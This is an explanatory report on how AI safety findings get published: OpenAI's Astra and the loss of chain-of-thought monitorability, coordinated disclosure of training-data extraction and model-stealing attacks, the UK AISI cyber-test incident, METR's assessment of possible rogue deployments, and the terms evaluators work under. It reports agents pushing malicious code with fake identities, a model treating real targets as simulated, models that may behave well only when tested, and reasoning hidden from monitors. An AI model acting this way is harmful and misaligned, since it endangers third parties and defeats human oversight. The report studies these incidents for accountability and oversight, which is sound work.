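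### The dispute over OpenAI's Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth, or a looped Transformer, in its new model Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, explains that the model sends information through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. In the earlier example, if 50 of the 100 layers ran four times each, one pass would allow 250 steps instead of 100. The 1,000-step problem would then need four passes instead of ten, so the model would have fewer occasions to write down what it was doing.

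Companies have good commercial reasons to want this. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power. Hidden reasoning is also harder for a competitor to copy.

Pachocki responded on 2 September that he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Kahn reports that he and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Gizmodo noted that Pachocki did not deny using the technique, and Davies and Bearman wrote in November that OpenAI had still not categorically confirmed it.

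OpenAI's system card, published on 3 September, gave the critics stronger evidence than the leak had. In passages that Davies and Bearman quote, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and said that Astra could do many more tasks without any chain of thought. OpenAI also found that Astra was much better than earlier models at controlling what its reasoning showed.

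Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another co-author of the position paper, wrote that day that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026). Gizmodo quotes him as saying this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo, also a co-author, worried more about precedent. He told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications.

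Much of the disagreement was about the cause. At a press briefing, Pachocki called the loss of monitorability "largely just a general consequence of increasing intelligence", as quoted in The Deep View's *Why Astra's opacity problem could force a pause*. A more capable model can solve a problem in fewer steps and has less need to write them down. Google DeepMind's experience offers some support for this. It described its new Gemini 4 Argon as more challenging to monitor than past models, though still legible. But looping could have the same effect, and both explanations could be true. Testing them separately would require looped and ordinary models of similar ability, and outsiders don't have such a pair.

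If Pachocki is right, a ban on looping would achieve little, because better models would stop writing down their reasoning anyway. If Greenblatt's worry about architecture is right, each company is making a choice it could reverse, and might if its competitors did too.

A week after the release, Greenblatt and two colleagues suggested a way to find out more in Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). They asked companies to report externally verified figures for "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest calculation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. Google DeepMind researchers had defined this measure earlier in the year. In the invented example, the figure rises from 100 to 250. Publishing the figure would reveal much less than publishing the design, although a competitor that knew the number of layers could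 probably guess that the model looped some of them.

Two more co-authors, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, proposed that any developer moving away from chains of thought should have to show that monitorability has not suffered. Davies and Bearman describe this as one of several proposals made since their first version in July. The proposal would put the burden of proof on the developer, which the position paper did not do.

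### Does a consensus paper commit anyone?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told his followers that if the leak was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". The position paper sets no such redline. A developer that considers a less monitorable design and then uses it has still followed the paper's recommendation, and outsiders can't tell how seriously it considered the alternative. The Frontier Model Forum's wording is stronger, but a company could still decide that all else was not equal.

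The requests for publication are easier to check. OpenAI ran monitorability tests on Astra and published the bad results, as the paper had recommended. It probably did not document its decision about the architecture, since it had not clearly confirmed what the architecture was. Pachocki promised more details later. If OpenAI did use looping, documenting that decision is the recommendation it can least easily claim to have met.

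Supporters of consensus papers can fairly point out that reporting improved. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, in March 2026, was the first to report uplift as part of a normal model release, and by October all three companies had disclosed it. The paper may not have caused this, since some of the same people wrote the paper and designed OpenAI's tests, and they might have pushed for publication anyway. But critics could cite it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, and Gizmodo both noted that Pachocki had helped write the request for such reporting. Even when a footnote keeps a paper from binding an employer, a chief scientist who helped write it can be embarrassed if the company seems to ignore it.

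Embarrassment did not stop the release, however. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability, and the Astra case supports them. The paper helped establish that companies should report how monitorable their models are, but not how monitorable a model must be before release. Setting that minimum would require an agreed test and a threshold. Law can add some force to the reporting norm. Constantin writes that the EU's code of practice turns the paper's request into a filing with the EU's AI Office.

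### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

A shorter text, "Pacing the Frontier", attracted far more signatures in July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but does not call for a slowdown now. It had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta.

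The letter contains no research results, so nobody had to clear any. Its factual claims are general, such as that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Almost a quarter of the first signatories (267) were anonymous on the public list, which would be very unusual for a research paper. Their employers could hardly object to their names being disclosed, though signing might still have been awkward for people whose managers disagreed. The request was also legally safer than a private agreement to slow down, because the signatories addressed it to the government.

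The companies were more openly involved in the letter than they had been in the position paper. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So at least one employer had some influence over the text of a statement presented as coming from employees. Altman's remark is more than any company has said about its part in the chain-of-thought paper, though it doesn't reveal which words OpenAI changed.

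Critics found the result too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, called it "softpedaling" and objected to the phrase "may need the option to buy time". But in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the wording was deliberately ambiguous, and rightly so, because it let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or when to act. The Decoder also observed that the signatories did not agree with each other.

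At least six of the position paper's authors also signed the letter, including Pachocki, Dragan and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI. Vague wording helped both texts win support across rival companies, but the paper asked the companies to measure and report something, so Davies and Bearman could check what each company had done in response. The letter's only request was to the US government, so OpenAI had no request to meet when it released Astra five weeks later.

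## What happens when research exposes a weakness in a rival's model?

When researchers at one company find a weakness in another company's model, they normally follow coordinated disclosure, because publishing the weakness straight away could help criminals. They tell the model's maker privately, give it a set time to fix the problem, and discuss with it which details would still be dangerous to publish. AI researchers borrowed the practice from computer security, where Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularized a 90-day limit.

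Coordinated disclosure gives a model's developer notice of a paper but no right to approve it. Suppose company A's researchers report a flaw to company B on 1 March. Under a 90-day limit, they may publish on 30 May, whether or not B has fixed the flaw. B can ask them to wait longer or remove a detail, but they can refuse. If B had a right of approval, it could stop the paper by never replying.

The 90-day limit applies only to B. A's own publication review can still delay the paper for longer or block it, as DeepMind's reportedly did with a paper on ChatGPT's vulnerabilities.

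### OpenAI's 90 days in 2023

Google DeepMind has let its staff publish at least one paper exposing a weakness in a rival's model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that outsiders could get OpenAI's ChatGPT to reproduce text from its training data, including people's contact details. Seven of the ten authors listed Google DeepMind as an affiliation, and none listed OpenAI.

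According to the team's web post, *Extracting training data from ChatGPT*, one researcher noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023, and on 31 July the team found that some of the output matched a public dataset. The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. OpenAI therefore learned of the problem 50 days after the first sign of it, and the public learned of it after 140 days.

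OpenAI got time to act before the paper was published, but apparently had nothing cut from it. The paper's disclosure statement mentions no request from OpenAI to leave anything out, and the team published its method along with 100 of the longest passages it had recovered. The team also sent early drafts to the makers of the openly available models in the study.

It is less clear what OpenAI changed. In the paper, the researchers thank the company for helping to mitigate the vulnerability but give no details. According to Security Affairs, OpenAI either trained the model to refuse the requests the researchers had used or filtered them out. But the Security Affairs account closely follows a passage in the team's post about what a developer could do, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI did.

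The more important point in that passage is that blocking one attack is much easier than fixing the fault behind it. ChatGPT had memorised part of its training data, and a filter would not change that. A 90-day limit works well when a company can repair its software in that time. If the fault comes from how the company trained the model, the researchers may have to publish while part of the problem remains. Nasr and colleagues judged that it was safe to publish by then and that people needed the warning.

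Waiting had drawbacks too. People whose details ChatGPT could reveal had no part in the arrangement and did not learn of the weakness until November. The secret was also less secure than it seemed, because other researchers had noticed the underlying behaviour in early August without realising that the output was training data.

### The number OpenAI asked researchers to withhold

Several of the same people went further in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), which recovered some hidden technical details of commercial models through the APIs that customers use. Nine of the 14 authors were at Google DeepMind, and this time one was at OpenAI: Eric Wallace, who had signed the 2023 paper from the University of California, Berkeley.

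According to a web post with the same title as the paper *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers notified every service they knew to be vulnerable in December 2023, along with several others that might be vulnerable to a variant of the method. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out later that month. Both companies restricted the use of two API settings together, which made the method more expensive but not impossible.

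OpenAI had more influence here than in 2023, because the researchers asked its permission before testing the method on its models. They measured the width of five models, which helps to estimate a model's total size. They published the widths of three older models that OpenAI had retired, and withheld the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The accounts of this decision differ slightly. A note in the paper says that OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the number, while the main text says they decided, in discussions with OpenAI, to withhold it. The web post attributes the decision to their disclosure agreement. All three accounts could be true, and none mentions a right to block the whole paper. But Wallace presumably needed permission from OpenAI, his employer, to sign, so the company may have reviewed the text both as his employer and as the maker of the models.

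In return, OpenAI confirmed that the researchers' measurements were correct, including the ones they withheld. The researchers could not have obtained this confirmation alone. They then deleted the data from the attack, although a rival's employees could still remember what had been measured.

Withholding GPT-3.5 Turbo's width from one paper did not prevent public discussion of it, because a company can negotiate only with researchers who come to it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that another team, Finlayson and colleagues, had found the same vulnerability. That team published its own estimate of the width, about 4,096, in the same month.

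The paper names Google's PaLM-2 as vulnerable but reports measurements only for OpenAI's commercial models, because the team could get advance permission only for those. The team, mostly Google DeepMind employees, therefore published figures about a competitor's products but not about their employer's. The paper doesn't explain why permission for Google's models was unavailable.

### The UK cyber test of July 2026

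Disclosure was much faster in July 2026, when an outside tester discovered the problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. It had deliberately given the models internet access, and had switched off their external safeguards against cyberattacks to measure their full abilities. Some agents then acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

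AISI detected the activity on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later on 4 August, says the institute first notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had contacted. Waiting 90 days would have achieved little, since the tested configurations were not on sale and AISI could fix its own test environment.

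OpenAI (2026) published its account the same day and says AISI had told it on 3 August. That left one day, which is enough to check some facts but hardly enough to negotiate a report, so AISI seems to have been giving OpenAI notice rather than asking for its approval.

OpenAI wrote that two of the 19 events involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol and that the other 17 involved models from "another lab". Almost anyone interested could still find out which lab it was, because OpenAI linked to AISI's report, which named Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also named both companies that day and quoted a statement from Anthropic about the incident.

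OpenAI's post also left out how many times AISI had run each model, without which readers can't compare the two. AISI supplied the numbers.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

Mythos 5 clearly did worse in this test, but the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left online, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete by legitimate means. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere.

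The overlap between agents also made it hard for OpenAI to describe only its own model. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions involved an access token that "another lab's agent" had left in public, so OpenAI could leave out the rival's name but had to mention its model to explain the action.

AISI's technical report also printed the instructions given to the agents. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) contrasted this with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been publishing. After reading the instructions, he argued that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. Anyone who disagrees can check his argument against the original wording, which they couldn't do with only a company's paraphrase.

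### What the October accounts added

Anthropic described the test on its own site on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and said it was analysing what had happened. Its next publication, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), from 9 September, explicitly excludes the AISI test. It covers four other cases, in which a testing partner had connected Claude models to the internet by mistake.

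Anthropic published its analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on 23 October. It refers to AISI's August report and gives a figure of nine runs out of 43, which matches the August numbers. AISI (2026) published a follow-up the same day that also refers to the July incident, so all these accounts concern the same test.

Anthropic's summary counted runs, whereas OpenAI had counted events. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of runs but was responsible for 89% of the unsanctioned actions. Both figures are accurate, but they give very different impressions when seen alone.

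By October readers already knew which models were involved, and the new findings were mostly about why the models had behaved this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models, which corrects any impression from August that only Anthropic had a problem.

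AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested. The difference matters because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test may not behave well in use. If the two had needed to agree on one text, they might have used vaguer wording that hid the dispute.

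### Should each company name only itself?

OpenAI had good reasons to let others name Anthropic. It was relying on AISI's account of Anthropic's model and probably could not have checked the details. It also competes with Anthropic, so even an accurate statement about Claude could have looked like an attack. If companies expect rivals to publicise whatever they learn about each other, they will probably share less. A company that names itself can also explain what happened and correct mistakes.

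How much harm this restraint does depends on whether somebody else publishes the name. In the AISI case, AISI's report did so the same day. Without it, readers might have had to wait 27 days for Anthropic's post or even 80 days for its full analysis, though probably less, because Anthropic had reported three of its other incidents on 30 July. Even a few weeks' delay could matter to other testers. AISI says that it had been common practice to test models with internet access and without the usual safeguards, and anyone still testing Mythos 5 that way needed a warning within days. Ordinary customers had less to lose from a delay because they could not buy the model in that configuration.

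Leaving out a name also casts suspicion on companies that did nothing wrong, since "another lab" could mean any of several.

OpenAI's post is a better example of the harm this can do. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, had accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet, and an OpenAI model broke into a real website. OpenAI added that related incidents in the same environment had involved "other labs", which it didn't name. Anthropic's account of its four incidents describes a very similar mistake by a testing partner, so Anthropic was probably one of those labs. But readers can't confirm this from OpenAI's post, or tell whether another company was involved and kept quiet.

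A deadline could preserve most of the benefits of letting companies speak first. The tester would give each company a few days to name itself, then name all of them. Project Zero began trying something similar in July 2025. About a week after it reports a flaw, it announces which company and product are affected but withholds the technical details until later.

This would suit the July 2026 test, because the incident was over and the affected people needed to know. It would have been riskier with ChatGPT in 2023, because other researchers had already seen the strange behaviour that August. An announcement that ChatGPT had an unfixed privacy flaw might have prompted one of them to investigate further.

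## How does an outside evaluator publish findings about several companies?

An outside evaluator can publish without anyone's permission if it tests only models that anyone can download. METR did this in early 2025 with two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels both studies "No company involvement". An evaluator needs a company's help to study models the company uses only internally, and the company can ask for some control over the results in return. METR negotiated such terms with four rivals, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for the *Frontier Risk Report* it published in May 2026.

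### From contracts to the public report

METR had described the plan in a progress report the previous November (METR, 2025). It wanted to assess the risk that each company would lose control of its AI, and to combine these assessments into public reports on the whole industry. It would look at each company as a whole instead of a single model. Evaluators usually test a model around the time of its release, which reveals little about a stronger model that the company's own staff may already be using.

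The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR structure the exercise and negotiate the agreements. METR has described their main terms, but the contracts do not seem to be public.

METR's assessment covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including the full chains of thought that some companies hide from outside users. METR also drew on public sources and on a separate exercise inside Anthropic that an employee there had initiated.

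METR then wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report. A week before the planned release, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy and told them it was not asking for approval, but it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

METR avoided many of the problems of a co-authored paper by settling the facts before it wrote the public text. Each company presumably reviewed only material about itself, so no company had to check another's cuts, and two companies could not demand incompatible wording. A company that disliked METR's conclusions in the draft could point out errors but could not block the report. The companies also did not have to write about a competitor, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about each other in their parallel reports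 of 2025.

METR's main conclusion was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", which are groups of agents that run on their own without people's knowledge or permission. The agents did not have the means to make these deployments highly robust against efforts to detect and stop them, but METR expected this to change substantially within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the study the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risks to date, though this is METR's judgement of its own work. The study gave METR, an outsider, a view of four competitors that none of them had of the others.

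### What the redaction statement promises

In a one-sentence statement at the top of the report, METR told readers that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers couldn't check this, but METR had seen the redacted material and was staking its reputation on the claim.

The promise depends heavily on METR's judgment, because METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR calls this "a subjective judgment call". The companies also removed some interesting details that supported the main claims, and METR did not flag those cuts.

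Suppose an evaluator has ten examples behind its conclusion that companies supervise their AI agents poorly, and the companies remove six. The other four are enough to support the conclusion, so the evaluator can honestly report that nothing important is missing. But a sceptical reader has only four examples to judge, and a reader with a different question, such as which kind of supervision works best, may have lost the only useful example.

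The statement also covers only information that METR received. If a company never handed over an embarrassing document, METR would have had no need to redact it. METR acknowledges part of this problem by calling for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public.

A company could have METR publish a fact without the company's name instead of removing it, but with only four companies in the study, readers might still guess the source.

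### What METR chose not to write

METR attributes some of the gaps to its own decisions. It says its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller choices. For example, it set "a relatively high bar" for contesting a redaction. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. It also tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

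METR could defend each cut of a weak and irrelevant claim, since a careful editor would have made it anyway. But if METR was slower to cut weak and irrelevant compliments, the report as a whole would make the companies look slightly better than the evidence did. METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite these pressures.

The lack of comparisons probably hurts readers more. A government or business customer can't learn from the report which company had the weakest safeguards, and that company has less reason to improve if nobody can identify it. But the companies might have shared much less information for a ranking, and a comparison of capabilities could have encouraged the companies that were behind to hurry, as Shevlane and colleagues warned. The four rivals might have had trouble under competition law if they had agreed among themselves to suppress comparisons, but METR doesn't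 compete with them and describes the choice as its own.

METR relies on companies for the access and free model use that its evaluations need, and a company that felt badly treated could decline to take part next time. Money explains little of this caution, because METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and donations fund its work.

### How silent withdrawal can bias a report

Each company could silently leave METR's study any time before it approved any of its non-public information for publication. METR says a company could do this for any reason. METR wrote the private reports before the companies gave that approval, so a company could apparently find out how it had done before deciding whether to stay.

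Letting companies withdraw after they see their results can mislead readers. Suppose five companies join a study of how much of their AI agents' work they monitor. Companies A to D monitor 95%, 90%, 85% and 80% of it, and company E monitors 20%. If all five stay, the average is 74% and the lowest figure is 20%. If E reads its private report and leaves, the average rises to 87.5% and the lowest figure to 80%. The evaluator can then truthfully write that every participating company monitored at least 80% of its agents' work. A regulator might conclude that the industry doesn't need a minimum standard, because the report omits the company that most needs one.

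A redaction statement would not correct this. METR's statement covers redactions by "participating companies", and E would presumably no longer count as one.

E could also influence the report by hinting that it might leave. The evaluator would then have to choose between softening a passage and losing a fifth of the study. METR doesn't report any such threat, but it says it offered the silent exit partly to maintain good relationships.

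The case for keeping departures secret is that companies also leave for innocent reasons, such as a security dispute or a shortage of staff. Suppose that 20 of every 100 companies would get bad results and half of those would leave, along with one in ten of the 80 with good results. Ten companies with bad results and eight with good ones would then leave. Readers would have reason to be more suspicious of a company that left, since its chance of having bad results would be about 56% instead of 20%. But if they suspected every company that left, they would be wrong about nearly half of them, and a company that foresaw this might never join.

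An evaluator could remove most of the bias by making companies commit to staying in before they see their private reports. A company might still leave over a security dispute, but not over bad results. Fewer companies would probably join on those terms, and METR was running a pilot with no established template, so it had some reason to make joining easy. An evaluator could also publish how many companies started and how many finished, without naming those that left, but there are so few leading developers that readers could often guess who was missing.

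It is unknown whether any company withdrew from METR's study. A promise not to disclose withdrawals makes it awkward for METR to announce that no company withdrew, because readers would notice if a later report left out that statement. METR lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted frontier risk assessments, but Amazon is not in the report. This is not evidence that Amazon joined this study, let alone that it withdrew, but the promise makes it harder for METR to clear up such questions, even for a company that did nothing wrong.

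If a fifth company had secretly left, that would cast more doubt on METR's reassuring finding than on its alarming one. Agents at the other four could still plausibly start a small rogue deployment. But METR also found that agents could not make such a deployment highly robust, and this might be false at the missing company if its security was weaker than the others'.

### Approval rights when only one company is involved

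A company has more power over a report that is only about itself. If it withdraws, the evaluator usually has to rely on public information, whereas an evaluator who loses one of four companies still has three to write about.

Publication terms for such reports vary widely. In a survey of developers, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed several possible arrangements. These ranged from letting evaluators publish without the company's approval after the model's release to having the company review the report and publish it itself.

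OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with evaluators who tested models before release. One required the evaluator to submit any publication to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". OpenAI said it reviewed these publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and listed reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that had passed, but the excerpt does not limit OpenAI to those two reasons for refusing. Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator bound by it would have needed permission to tell readers how much control OpenAI had. A third lets researchers publish results from a publicly available version of a model without written approval.

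Anthropic had similar power over some of METR's work as late as October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review and redact any part of it, though it did neither. The reviewers made small changes to the wording and method after hearing from Anthropic, but kept all their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic introduced new terms for evaluators, and expected different terms in future.

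An unused veto is better than a used one, but it can still influence authors who know it exists. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose the veto, which at least lets readers decide how much to worry about this influence.

Evaluators can also help readers judge a company's cuts to its own report. When Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, METR (2025) had access to further evidence and reviewed the redactions. It found that Anthropic's public reasons justified them on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. Such a review is more useful than a company's own assurance, although readers still have to trust METR.

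### The dispute over publication rights in October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations.

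According to these sources, the companies worried that "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company, could take its secrets to a rival. The negotiators had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A third person, who knew about earlier dealings, told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. The same overlap can occur in a joint paper.

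The talks seem to have moved quickly. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One source said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, while it keeps a right to review and approve reports by newer evaluators as they learn how its models work. That is hard to reconcile with the veto it still formally held over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which METR published a week later, since METR had tested a Claude model as early as 2023. Anthropic may have been describing its new terms or its usual practice rather than the terms for that review.

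OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes secret details and that evaluators can tell readers when the cuts are large. If the new contracts match this statement, this was a clear change from the written approval in its 2025 contracts.

OpenAI had already said it wanted some influence over the timing of publication. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI's seven principles for assessors included time to fix the problems they found before they published. This delay is much like coordinated disclosure.

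### Conclusions without the evidence

Two days after the Reuters article, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was starting to get "employee-like access", and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not publish everything because some information could help malicious users and some, such as details of its computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see much of this information and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

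METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, was an early test of this approach. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could at least see roughly where the gaps were.

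These gaps are larger than any METR flagged at the top of its report on the four companies, even though METR had deeper access this time. The deeper access may be part of the reason, since an evaluator that sees more confidential information has more it can't publish. The subject also mattered, because METR could support a general warning about rogue agents with public sources and facts from four companies, but evidence about how one company speeds up its research is something its competitors would want.

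METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that day. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic's power to remove facts evidently did not stop METR from disagreeing with it publicly.

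Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that readers should have to rely on evaluators' conclusions. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the study of how people could lose control of AI is still very young, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A financial auditor can certify a company's accounts without publishing every receipt because accountants have agreed on rules for adding them up. AI evaluators don't yet have such rules, so the public can't tell whether another expert would have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence.

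METR's own account supports this argument. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Outside scrutiny would be most useful in that situation. Anthropic's worry about speeding up its rivals is also reasonable, and is partly about safety. A second evaluator with the same access could show whether independent experts agreed, without either evaluator publishing the redacted evidence.

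Even without that evidence, METR's conclusions affected public debate. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the conclusions raised concerns that AI companies were close to having models build stronger successors on their own, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a different task, and METR's is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

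In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit research lab Transluce details the terms of its six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control over its report. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and will list the access it asked for and whether OpenAI granted it.

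If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about a redaction, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has authority over OpenAI and will also receive the unredacted findings. Transluce doesn't say who makes the final decision if they still disagree.

The terms are stricter for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one, but is not allowed to publish any results about it. If that model deceives its users and the released ones don't, the committee will learn of it but the public won't. Transluce might be able to publish its results after OpenAI releases the model, but it hasn't said so. METR's report on the four companies, by contrast, was largely about internal models.

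Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether its models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo treated the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential condition.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a post by Apollo that describes further terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

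The rule about conversations makes sense because an employee may be mistaken or may be describing another team's work. But if no other evidence exists, OpenAI can keep an awkward fact out of the report by declining to confirm it, and readers would learn only that something was missing.

Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, has a different role. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

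The table compares the agreements whose publication terms are best known.

| Report or agreement | Could the company block the report? | What could it remove? | What could the evaluator reveal about cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's strictest contract excerpt, 2025 | Yes | Anything, by refusing approval | Not specified |
| METR's report on four companies, May 2026 | No, but it could withdraw earlier | Its own non-public information | Those that METR judged highly relevant |
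| METR's misalignment review for Anthropic, October 2026 | Yes | Any part | METR disclosed the veto and that Anthropic cut nothing |
| METR's research-speed assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | METR mentions no veto | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made cuts and whether findings depended on them |
| Transluce's pilot with OpenAI | Transluce has editorial control | Non-public information, on request, and all results on internal-only models | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
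| Apollo's pilot with OpenAI | Apollo mentions no veto | Confidential information, on request, but not just because it is unfavourable | How they affected the conclusions |

By late 2026 the companies were relying less on vetoes and more on redactions that evaluators could discuss. This helps readers, who can see that something is missing and ask why. But it has not settled how much evaluators get to see. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that.

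Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. Only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of Altman's promise.

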